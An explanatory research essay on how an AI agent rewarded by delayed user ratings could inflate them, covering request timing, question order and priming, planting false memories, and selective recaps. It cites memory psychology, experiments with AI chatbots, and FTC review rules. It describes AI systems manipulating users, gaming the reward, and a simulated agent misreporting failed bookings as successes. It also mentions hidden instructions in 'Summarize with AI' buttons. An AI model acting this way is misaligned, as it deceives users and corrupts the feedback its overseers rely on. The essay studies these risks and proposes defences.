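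The timing had a negligible effect on the ratings, sentiment and length of the reviews. *Ask for customer reviews at the right time* (2023), a news summary, mentions only one exception, which is how specific the reviews were.

This is fairly good evidence that a two-week delay does not by itself raise or lower product ratings much. But the reminders went out on a fixed schedule, whereas an agent that controls the request could wait until the customer has had a good day with the product. The experiments also compared only customers who chose to write a review, and the reminders changed how many did. If an early reminder discouraged some dissatisfied customers from reviewing and made the others harsher, the two effects could cancel out, although nothing in the results points to this.

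The reviews were also about products, whereas Ruth is asked to judge advice from an assistant that may have helped her again the day before. The transport and phone studies suggest that recent experience can influence an answer, but the people in them were rating a trip or connection that was still in progress or had just ended.

### Mood at the moment of asking

A success might also raise a rating by putting the user in a good mood. The classic evidence is *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In the first experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, then judged how happy and satisfied they were with their lives. In the second, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a better mood reported more satisfaction with their lives. Schwarz and Clore proposed that people use their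 current mood as information about their lives in general, without noticing that the mood has some other cause.

Later studies found much smaller effects of mood than the 1983 study in which sunny weather changed how people judged their whole lives. They weaken the case that a well-timed request could change how users judge an assistant. Researchers repeated mood experiments of this kind nine times, with between 118 and 401 participants each, and most produced no significant effect. The significant effects were substantially smaller than those in the earlier research. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, also calls the 1983 study well known but cites several later studies that found generally small effects.

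People do seem to think their current feelings affect how they judge their well-being. When Ross, Eyman and Kishchuck asked Canadian adults in 1986 how they had arrived at such a judgment, 41% to 53% of the reasons they gave concerned how they felt at that moment. This is consistent with the replications, because someone who mentions feeling good today may feel good on most days, and would then give much the same answer on another day.

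Nobody in these experiments rated an assistant. Most people have a settled idea of how happy they are, but Ruth may never have thought about how helpful the assistant was until the request arrived. Her mood might affect a newly formed judgment more, although that is a guess. Still, an agent that waited for cheerful moments would probably gain little from mood alone. It could also gain from selection, as in the example where nobody's opinion changed.

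### The questions that come first

An agent that writes the rating request can ask other questions first. In a 1988 experiment, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of −0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently, the dating question made students think about dating, and they then used it to judge their lives.

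Later evidence again points to a weaker effect. In 2018, the replication project Many Labs 2 repeated a closely related experiment that had asked people about their relationship and their life as a whole. Among more than 7,000 participants, the correlation between the two answers was slightly lower when the relationship question came first, the opposite of the original finding. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* concludes that judgments of well-being are fairly stable and "somewhat resistant to priming", where priming means influence from whatever has just come to mind.

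A critique on the psychology blog Replication Index makes the more general objection that deliberately putting people in a mood, or drawing their attention to a topic, can show only that people *may* use this information, not that they do when they answer an ordinary survey. This is a good objection about what surveys measure, but it is less reassuring about training. An agent that controlled the rating request would be in the experimenter's position, and could try many topics on many users and keep those that raised its ratings.

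A strong order effect doesn't necessarily raise the average rating. In the dating experiment, asking about dates first made the two answers more strongly correlated, which could raise reported happiness for students with many dates and lower it for those with few. Suppose a question about a laptop's screen moves each buyer's rating 0.3 points towards their opinion of the screen. If half of the buyers love the screen and half hate it, the average stays the same. An agent with information about each buyer's tastes could ask Ruth about the screen she likes and another buyer about the keyboard he likes, raising both ratings by 0.3 points.

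Besides bringing a topic to mind, the wording of the rating question can imply a good outcome. "How much did the assistant help you find a laptop you love?" presupposes that the assistant helped and that Ruth loves the laptop. The question is also about finding a laptop she likes, so she could truthfully give a high score because of the screen, without considering whether the assistant was right about the battery.

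### Rules on asking for reviews

Regulators already restrict some of these techniques in public reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans fake reviews, payment for reviews that express a particular sentiment, and certain reviews by company insiders who do not disclose their connection. It also covers company-run review sites that pose as independent, fake indicators of influence on social media, and some ways of suppressing reviews. The FTC can seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule.

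FTC staff confirm in their published answers to businesses that the rule does not specifically ban asking only happy customers for reviews, but they warn that the practice could still violate the FTC Act, the broader law against unfair and deceptive practices. They point to the agency's Endorsement Guides, which tell advertisers not to obtain or suppress reviews in ways that misrepresent what consumers think of their products.

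The ban on suppression is also narrower than it sounds. One part covers threats, intimidation and knowingly or recklessly false public accusations against reviewers. The other bars a business from misleading people into thinking its site shows most or all of the reviews submitted when it has withheld some for being negative. To explain why it needed this second part, the FTC cited its investigation of Yotpo, which managed reviews for online shops. More than 4,500 of Yotpo's clients were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews.

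Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes a case closer to choosing whom to ask. The FTC alleged that Digital Forensics Corporation directed dissatisfied customers to fake Better Business Bureau websites, where no reviews would be published. The FTC called this unlawful in its complaint but did not charge it separately, and the article concludes that the rule does not cover such conduct.

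Under the rule, wording matters mainly when the business offers something in return for a review. A restaurant may not offer customers a $5 coupon to "tell us how much you loved your visit", because this implies that only a positive review will earn the coupon. The provision is about buying reviews, so it would not apply to the same request without the coupon.

The provision on insiders is more lenient about requests sent to all customers. A business that emails every purchaser does not break it if one of them is an employee who writes a review without disclosing the connection. Businesses therefore don't have to check every recipient, and asking everyone is the safer choice.

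Ruth's rating would probably fall outside the rule. FTC staff define a consumer review as an evaluation submitted to and published on a site that displays such evaluations, but her score goes privately to the company that trains the assistant. If the company advertised its average score, the Endorsement Guides could matter more, because they treat advertised consumer survey results as a claim about what customers can typically expect.

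The Guides include an example of survivorship bias. An advertisement for a weight-loss programme truthfully states that people who stay for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only one in five people who start the programme stay that long. According to the eCFR text, this disclosure is inadequate because it does not tell people what to expect if they start the programme. A company that advertised the satisfaction of its remaining users would make much the same mistake.

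### Random requests from someone else

The simplest defence is to have someone other than the agent ask for ratings. A separate system or an outside survey firm draws users at random from everyone who received advice and sends each of them the same question at a random time. The agent then can't choose whom to ask, wait for a success before asking, or choose the wording. The company can also measure how much the agent's control over requests affects ratings by letting it send some requests itself and comparing the averages.

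How the company chooses the day of the request affects how well the agent can predict it. A request that always comes on the thirtieth day is easy to prepare for. Choosing a day at random from the first sixty is better, but if no request has arrived by the end of day 58, the agent can work out that there is an even chance of one on day 59. A constant chance of 1 in 30 each day avoids this, because the agent can't use the time already waited to predict when the request will come. The average wait is still thirty days. However, about a fifth of users would get the request in the first week, perhaps before the battery had ever failed, and about 5% would still be waiting after ninety days. The company could set a minimum wait before the daily draw begins, but the agent would then know that no request will come in the first weeks.

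Sending rating requests at random does not correct for users who ignore them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 40% of them answer, while only 20% of the 400 dissatisfied users do. The company receives 240 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied answers and concludes that 75% of its users are satisfied. Without assumptions about the 680 who didn't answer, it can only infer that the true figure is between 24% and 92%.

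An agent can also influence who answers. If it tells contented users how much their feedback helps, and 50% more of them respond, the company receives 360 satisfied answers and the same 80 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction appears to be 82%. The agent can do this without knowing when the request is coming, as long as it recognises contented users. Simulated experiments such as those by Williams and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn to tell apart users who respond differently.

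The company can reduce this bias by paying a random sample of the silent users to answer, or by comparing silent users with those who answered, using facts it already has, such as who returned the laptop. Both methods can leave some bias, because some people will refuse the payment and users who kept the laptop may still differ in how they feel about it.

The assistant may also learn that a user has been asked for a rating. Ruth might mention the request while asking about something else, which would give the assistant one more conversation with her before she answers. The company could record such conversations and compare ratings with and without them, but users who contact the assistant just before rating it may differ from those who do not.

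Even an agent that never learns the rating date could send Ruth a cheerful recap every week, so that one would always be recent. Random timing makes it harder to influence her rating than if the agent could send a single recap on day 29, because most of the messages would come long before the rating and Ruth might tire of them. But the agent could still talk to her throughout the month about what had happened.

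## Can an AI system plant false details in a user's memory?

Even if rating requests are sent at random, the agent can still talk to Ruth all month, and some of what it tells her could be false. Suppose that in the third week it asks, "How are you finding the laptop since the update fixed the battery?" No update fixed the battery. It has lasted lately only because Ruth has been working shorter days. By the thirtieth day, she may remember the fault as fixed and rate the advice higher than she would have otherwise.

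Misleading information that people encounter after an event can cause errors in their memory of it. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect* and have studied it since the 1970s. Several groups have recently tested it with AI systems.

### Broken glass and a stop sign

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the group not asked about speed.

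The students may have relied on more than the verb. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan recounts a conversation in which Loftus recalled that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, the question may have helped convince some of them that they had seen broken glass when they had only heard it break.

Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns introduced a false detail more directly in 1978. They showed participants slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign. Among other questions, they then asked whether another car had passed the red one while it was stopped at the sign, and they named the wrong sign to half the participants. When participants later had to pick the slide they had seen, 75% of those who had heard the right sign chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had heard the wrong one.

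The question appeared to be about a passing car, so participants had little reason to check the sign. Loftus told The Atlantic in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory. The assistant does the same when it asks Ruth for her opinion of the laptop in a question that presupposes the repair.

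### Changed memories or changed answers?

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that such results do not show that misinformation changes the original memory. Suppose 100 people watch a scene with a hammer in it, and 40 never notice the hammer. If all 100 must then choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, the 60 who noticed the hammer will choose it and half of the other 40 will guess correctly, so 80 will be right. Now suppose they all read a report that mentions a screwdriver before they choose. The 60 who noticed the hammer still choose it, but the other 40 choose the screwdriver because they remember it from the report. Only 60 people are right, although nobody has lost a memory. Some who remember the hammer might also defer to the report and choose the screwdriver.

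McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore left the false option out of the test and asked people to choose between a hammer and, say, a wrench. Misled participants should still have done worse if the report had damaged their memory of the hammer. Across six experiments, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for participants who had not been misled.

Recent work suggests that deference explains only part of the effect. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, 2026) repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Participants who read a misleading witness statement about the traffic sign reported the correct sign less often. In a second version, participants chose from four answers and bet points according to their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered instead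 of what they thought the researchers wanted. The effect became smaller but did not disappear.

The effect did not appear when the researchers showed the misleading event before the original one. They take this as evidence that later misinformation blocks or overwrites the earlier memory, but caution that the change of order might itself explain the result.

Ruth enters the same rating whether she now remembers the battery improving or simply takes the assistant's word for it, and training reinforces the message that led to that rating. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy. If she is only deferring to the assistant, a different questioner or a reward for accuracy might bring out what she really remembers, but better questions may not help if the false detail has replaced or blocked her memory.

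### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Loftus has also worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab on three experiments with AI. The first, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Fifty of them answered no questions before the memory test. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

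Fifty people answered these questions in a written survey and 50 in a chat that followed a fixed script. The last 50 talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. If someone agreed that there was a camera by the car, the chatbot might praise their attention and add that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

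Everyone took a memory test the same day, and nearly everyone took it again a week later:

| Condition | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, one week later | Confidence in false memories, same day (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

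The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of the participants. The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between their results shows the effect of GPT-4's comments. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the written survey's, which suggests the chat format alone contributed little.

The effect lasted a week, but the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group that wasn't questioned narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the unquestioned group made more errors over time. The first memory test might have contributed to those errors, since it asked everyone about the false details.

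The GPT-4 group's higher average confidence in false details partly reflects how many people the chatbot misled, not only how sure they were. Anyone who accepted a false detail scored at least 1, so the averages below 1 must include people who accepted none and scored 0. After a week, the GPT-4 group's average was still higher than that of the group without questioning (1.12 against 0.68). Confidence in true memories was above 2 in every group and did not differ significantly between groups.

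Chan and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more susceptible. People who knew less about chatbots accepted more false details, as did people who knew more about AI technology in general and people who were more interested in crime investigations. Age, gender, education and trust in the AI made no significant difference. These findings need repeating before anyone relies on them, because the researchers tested sixteen characteristics on 200 people and the two results about familiarity point in opposite directions.

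### Misleading conversations and edited pictures

The second experiment compared a misleading conversation with a misleading text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. They then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. The AI was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Finally, participants had to recall whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

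People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) also reports that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than no intervention or the honest versions, but that the difference could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

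The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their memories, whereas false memories in the robbery study came with higher confidence scores. This might be because GPT-4 told the robbery witnesses that their mistaken answers were correct. A user who is unsure what happened may give a middling score, so doubt could be less useful than false certainty to an agent rewarded for high ratings.

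Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, followed by a short game of Pac-Man. Each participant then saw either the same photographs, a set in which AI had edited half of them, or five-second AI videos made from one of those two sets. The edits included changing a woman's expression, adding a military vehicle and removing signs of melting ice. The researchers then asked what had been in the originals.

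When asked about the 12 photographs chosen for editing, people who saw the originals twice gave wrong answers 19% of the time. The figure was 31% for people who saw the edited photographs and 39% for those who saw videos made from them. Average confidence in false memories was 4.5 out of 7 among people who saw the originals and 5.4 among those who saw the videos. Younger people were slightly more susceptible, but familiarity with AI filters and scepticism about the media made no significant difference.

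An assistant that helped plan a holiday could illustrate its recap with brightened photographs, perhaps using an ordinary phone feature. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people would then misremember the weather, but it did not measure whether they would remember the trip as more enjoyable.

### Later experiments with AI summaries

Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Washington ran the clearest replication of the stop-sign result with AI. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that they showed people an animated car turning at a stop or yield sign and hitting a pedestrian. A day or two later, participants read a ChatGPT summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers told them to answer questions from their memory of the video.

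The analysis included 328 people. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. This gap of 39 percentage points is close to the 34 points that Loftus, Miller and Burns found with a human questioner nearly fifty years earlier. On this evidence, AI can have a large effect on memory without any special power over it.

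In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) also delayed the false account. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Chan and colleagues found no such effect of trust in the AI, but identifying with an institution may matter more than trusting an unfamiliar chatbot.

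### Advertising seen after tasting

The experiment closest to Ruth's case did not involve AI. In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory* (1999), Kathryn Braun asked people to taste orange juice, which she had made unpleasant for some of them by adding ingredients such as vinegar and salt. Some participants then saw an advertisement praising the juice. Later, those who had seen the advertisement tended to remember a better taste than those who had not, even when they had drunk a bad version.

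Braun proposed that people confuse the words and images of an advertisement with their own experience. If an assistant's message about Ruth's "crisp, bright screen and all-day battery" worked the same way, it would change her memory of how good the laptop was. That would affect her rating more directly than a false memory of an incidental detail.

Later studies led people to report experiences they had never had. Braun, Rhiannon Ellis and Loftus found in *Make My Memory* (2002) that a Disney advertisement featuring Bugs Bunny made people more confident that they had met him at a Disney park as children. Such a meeting was impossible because Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros. character. In *I Imagine, I Experience, I Like* (2011), Priyali Rajagopal and Nicole Montgomery showed people vivid advertisements for a fictional popcorn brand, and some later believed they had tried it.

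These experiments used cheap products that people had encountered briefly or not at all. A sip of juice leaves little to remember, and the people who tasted it had no reason to care about being right. Ruth uses her laptop every working day, so she has far more experience to check a flattering description against.

### Would training produce false statements?

The misleading chatbots in the MIT experiments were instructed to mislead. The experiments show that people can acquire false memories from an AI system, but not that an agent rewarded on outcomes would learn to create them.

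The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but its users were simulated. The idea that a real agent would learn to plant false memories comes from combining the two kinds of study.

Such an agent could start with ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Techno-Science reports that the Georgetown and Washington team also examined twenty ChatGPT and Gemini summaries of two short videos. All contained errors by the team's method of analysis, and nineteen did not mention that the car had hit the pedestrian. If mistakes like these happened to raise ratings, training would make them more common.

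A false statement can also lower ratings. Suppose that believing in the battery repair adds one point to a buyer's rating. In the robbery study, the GPT-4 group accepted 16 percentage points more false details after a week than the group without questioning. If the false repair claim had the same effect on laptop buyers, which nobody has tested, it would add about 0.16 points to the average rating. But if one buyer in ten realised the claim was false and took off two points, that would lower the average by 0.2 points, which is more than the gain.

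An agent would therefore do better with false details that few users can check. Ruth would know the assistant was wrong if it told her the battery had never died. She would be less likely to catch a false claim that light laptops had become much more expensive since she bought hers, or that she had originally asked for eight hours of battery life instead of a full working day.

### One's own money, health and work

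People may be harder to mislead about their own lives than about a stranger's robbery, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-delivered misinformation* reviews experiments in which researchers secretly altered people's own earlier answers. In one, witnesses picked a suspect from a line-up, and the researchers changed the record of their choice. Among those who did not notice, 54% later changed their pick, and 57% of those changes matched the false record. In another, people answered questions about their own past rule-breaking, then accepted only about 10% of the altered answers and detected the rest.

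That second result suggests that Ruth would usually object if the assistant misquoted her on something she knows well. But an agent that talks to thousands of users could still benefit from a false detail that one in ten of them accepts, if the others don't resent it much.

Other researchers have tried to implant entire childhood events. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated an experiment in which people heard a false story about getting lost in a shopping centre as children. They coded 35% of participants as reporting a false memory, compared with 25% in the original study. But Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of the same data that found no fully false memories. Many participants had described a real event or expressed serious doubt about the invented details.

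Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight implantation studies with 423 participants, which put the rate of false memories at 30.4%. The rate rose to 46.1% when researchers included information about the person in the suggestion and asked them to imagine the event, but didn't show a photograph of it. An assistant often has such information. If it has a record that Ruth was on the train to a client when the battery last failed, it could build a false detail around that journey. Personal information makes a false claim more plausible, but it is still much easier to distort someone's memory of part of a real month than to convince her that she bought a laptop when she didn't.

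People's knowledge of their own lives probably protects them against some false details better than others. Ruth can look up what she paid for her laptop, but not what the shop was charging for the other one that day. She will remember missing an important deadline, but perhaps not whether she was already behind before the battery died.

Users may be misled more easily about their health. Suppose an assistant recommends stretching exercises for someone's headaches and later remarks that they "used to be nearly every day", when they were actually twice a week. If the headaches are still twice a week, the user may now remember an improvement that didn't happen. Few people count their headaches, so the assistant's remark would be hard to dispute. The AI experiments described here did not test memories like these, and their participants lost nothing by being wrong.

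### What warnings and corrections achieve

Telling people that a text comes from an AI seems to do little to protect them from its false details. In the Georgetown and Washington experiment, the wrong sign did not have a significantly smaller effect on participants who believed an AI had written the summary than on those who believed a human had. The edited photographs in the MIT study were also labelled as AI-enhanced, and people still misremembered the originals. That study had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the label reduced the effect.

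A label shows where a message came from but not whether anything in it is wrong, so more specific warnings can work better. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same general story but differed in key details. The participants later heard an account containing misinformation. Warning them about it afterwards made them less likely to endorse the false details in a recognition test. The study is relevant to Ruth because her working days also resemble one another, which may make it easy to confuse events from different days.

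Spearing and colleagues tested two more active safeguards, looking for errors in the AI report and watching police body-camera footage. Both were largely effective, although the abstract of their conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection "partial". Ruth has no footage of her month. She could search a recap for mistakes, but she would be comparing it with her own memory, which might already be wrong.

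A correction can also remove a false belief without restoring the true memory. Suppose the company finds out that no update fixed the battery and tells Ruth before she gives her rating. She may stop believing in the repair but still be unsure how often the battery died. If later misinformation blocks or overwrites earlier memories, as Wiechert and colleagues' results suggest, she may not recover some of what she knew. The company would have to discover the false statement in time, which is difficult if the agent sends thousands of different messages.

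Asking people what happened before anyone can mislead them might help them remember it accurately. Dando and Adam found in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that a brief early interview by a chatbot led to better recall in a later investigative interview. An assistant could therefore strengthen a user's memory by asking neutral questions soon after an event. But *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* describes experiments in which people who took a memory test before reading a misleading account became more likely to repeat its errors. A company that asked Ruth about her battery in the second week could make her memory of it more accurate or, if the agent then gave her a false account, easier to distort.

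## Can true but selective reminders distort what users recall?

An assistant can change what a user remembers without saying anything false. Suppose that in a month with his laptop, Omar had six notable successes, such as a long video call that ran without trouble, and three notable problems with the battery. The assistant sends him a recap that accurately describes all six successes but doesn't mention the battery.

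The recap could raise Omar's rating by making the failures harder to remember. Psychologists call this *retrieval-induced forgetting*, where recalling some memories makes related ones harder to recall. Or Omar might remember the failures just as well, but think of the successes first when he gives his rating.

### Remembering oranges, forgetting bananas

*Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced the standard experiment. Thirty-six students studied pairs of words, such as "Fruit – Orange", for five seconds each. The pairs covered eight categories, with six words in each. The students then practised recalling three words from each of four categories, three times per word, using the category and the word's first two letters as a cue ("Fruit Or"). After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, they took a surprise test. They saw each category's name and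 had 30 seconds to write down every word they could remember from it.

| Words | Example | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Orange | 73.6% |
| Not practised, from a practised category | Banana | 37.5% |
| From a category without any practice | Hickory (a tree) | 48.4% |

The words in the last row are the baseline. Students studied them for as long as the other words and waited as long for the test. Different students practised different categories, so the results don't depend on some words being easier. Practising "Orange" helped students remember it, but they recalled words like "Banana" about 11 percentage points less often than the baseline words.

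### Competition or suppression?

Some psychologists explain this by competition between memories. Practice strengthens the link between "Fruit" and "Orange", so "Orange" gets in the way when the student searches for "Banana". A simple version of this account is the ratio rule:

chance of recalling Banana = strength of the Fruit–Banana link / total strength of all Fruit links

In one explanation, practising "Orange" increases the total strength of the links, so the chance of recalling "Banana" falls even though its own link is as strong as before. Others think that inhibition is involved. In their view, "Banana" also comes to mind when students try to recall "Orange", and they have to suppress it, which makes it harder to recall for some time.

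Anderson and colleagues found that recall fell 28% from baseline for typical members of a category, but only 15% for unusual members. This is evidence against the ratio rule, which did not predict the difference. Inhibition could explain it, because typical members are more likely to come to mind at the wrong moment and so need more suppression.

*Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014) combined 512 samples from 143 papers. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points of recall. It was about 11 points when people could recall items in any order, but only 5 when the researchers controlled the order. Part of the effect therefore seems to arise during the test, as people write down the practised items first and then struggle to find the rest. The paper concludes that the evidence largely supports inhibition, though inhibition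 does not easily explain some results.

In 17 samples, people reread some items instead of trying to recall them. Rereading caused no significant forgetting of the other items, with an average effect of 0.07. So if Omar just skims his recap, it may do little to make him forget the failures. A question such as "Remember which job you finished on the train last Tuesday?" makes him search his memory, so it is more likely to make him forget them.

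### When someone else does the remembering

People can also forget what another person leaves out. In *Silence Is Not Golden* (2007), Cuc, Koppel and Hirst had pairs of people study the same material. One person then recalled part of it aloud while the other listened. The listeners later had trouble remembering related material that the speaker had not mentioned. This also happened when the pairs talked freely about a story.

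Abel and Bäuml (2020), in *Retrieval-induced forgetting in a social context*, repeated the word-list version with 40 pairs. Listeners recalled 49% of the words the speaker had skipped in practised categories, compared with 60% of the words in categories the speaker had not practised. Speakers showed a similar gap, recalling 46% and 57%.

The listeners in this experiment had to judge how accurately the speaker was remembering. Abel and Bäuml report that the forgetting did not occur when Cuc and colleagues instead asked listeners to judge how smoothly the speaker recalled the material. The usual explanation is that people who check for accuracy search their own memories along with the speaker.

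This could be a problem for one safeguard against false details, which is asking people to look for errors. If the assistant asks Omar to check an accurate recap, he has to recall each success, which might make him more likely to forget the failures. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The effect extends beyond word lists to memories of real events. Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), in *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation*, found it in people's memories of the September 11 attacks, which were emotional and well rehearsed. Speakers and listeners remembered different details of that day, so a speaker can cause forgetting without sharing the listener's exact memories. Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012), in *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, studied people's memories of their own lives, and Abel and Bäuml report that researchers have found the effect in listeners' autobiographical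 memories. The speakers in all these experiments were people, so applying the results to a chatbot is an inference.

The forgetting is also incomplete. When Abel and Bäuml showed people the words and asked whether they had seen them before, listeners had less trouble than speakers recognizing the words the speaker had skipped. Omar might fail to think of the battery on his own but remember it at once if somebody asked about it.

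### Six successes and three failures

The listeners' results give a rough idea of how much a recap might change what Omar recalls. They remembered 83% of the words the speaker mentioned, 49% of the related words the speaker left out, and 60% of the baseline words. If Omar remembered occasions with his laptop at the same rates, he would on average recall:

| Effect of the recap | Successes (of 6) | Failures (of 3) | Failures as a share of what he recalls |
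|---|---|---|---|
| No recap | 3.6 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Successes become easier to recall | 5.0 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Successes become easier and failures harder to recall | 5.0 | 1.5 | 23% |

About two thirds of the change comes from remembering the successes better, so the recap would bias Omar's memory of the month even if it didn't make him forget anything. That matters because he might just read the recap without trying to recall the events, and rereading can strengthen memories without causing retrieval-induced forgetting.

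The order in which Omar remembers the occasions could also affect his rating. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, students wrote down the practised words far earlier than the others. Suppose Omar thinks of only two of the nine occasions before he gives his rating. Without a recap, the chance that both are successes is 6/9 × 5/8, or 42%. If the recap makes each success twice as strong in his memory, the chance under the ratio rule is 12/15 × 10/13, or 62%. He could still describe all three dead batteries if asked.

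How much his rating would change is less certain. The Many Labs 2 replication suggests that what comes to mind first doesn't always decide a judgment, and Omar may repeat an opinion of the assistant that he formed weeks ago.

A company could test whether forgetting plays a part by sending the recap to a random half of its users. Before the rating, it would ask a random half of each group to list any laptop problems they had had. If forgetting matters, people who received the recap should list fewer problems. If they list as many, and the recap raises ratings only among people who were not asked for a list, the recap probably just made the successes come to mind first.

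The content of the recap could also help separate the two explanations. Suppose it describes only days when the battery lasted well. Retrieval-induced forgetting should mainly affect related memories, such as the days when the battery died, and have less effect on Omar's memory of a sticking key. If instead successes simply come to mind first, he might overlook both problems.

### When does the forgetting wear off?

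Anderson and colleagues found forgetting after 20 minutes, and most later experiments fit into a single session of about an hour. Some researchers have tested people after a day or a week, but Murayama and colleagues describe the time limits of the effect as "largely unknown". Some psychologists expect it to fade because they think inhibition is temporary. A recap in the second week might therefore not change what Omar can recall on the thirtieth day, but one sent an hour before the rating request could change it considerably.

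The forgetting can also disappear when memories are closely connected. Murayama and colleagues compared experiments and found that recalling part of a text caused people to forget the rest when its sentences were poorly connected (an effect of 0.25), but not when the text was well organised (0.01). In some experiments, recalling part of a well-organised text helped people remember the rest, particularly after a long delay.

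Much of a real month is connected in this way. If Omar's battery died an hour after the video call, a reminder of the call might make him remember the dead battery too, and the recap could lower his rating. Training would then favour recaps built from successes unrelated to the failures. Ruth may find her dead batteries harder to forget because she has probably thought about each one several times, but the September 11 study suggests that going over a memory repeatedly does not fully protect it.

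### Assistants as keepers of the record

To write a recap like Omar's, an assistant needs some record of his month. Several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can store information about users and draw on it in later conversations. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that in one study, the system created 96% of the stored memories on its own and 4% at the user's explicit instruction.

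The 96% figure comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ChatGPT data donated by 80 users. The study searched the message before each of 2,050 stored memories for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found an explicit request in only 84. The remaining 96% could include requests that users worded differently. Memories that ChatGPT saved "on its own" still came from conversations with users, so the phrase doesn't mean that ChatGPT invented the information. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete what it has stored.

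*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates. On this evidence, ChatGPT usually selects which parts of a conversation to keep.

An assistant's rules for what to store could leave failures out of its record even if nobody had trained it on ratings. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is for ChatGPT to store information that will be useful across conversations, such as preferences and recurring tasks, and not short-lived facts. Omar's love of a bright screen is a lasting preference, but a battery that died one Tuesday might count as a short-lived fact. A recap based on the stored memories could then mention the screen and omit the battery. If the company also trained the assistant's storage choices on delayed ratings, the assistant could learn to store even fewer failures.

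Outsiders may also try to influence what an assistant stores. According to CJR, Microsoft found that 31 companies had tried to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons. The buttons carried hidden instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first.

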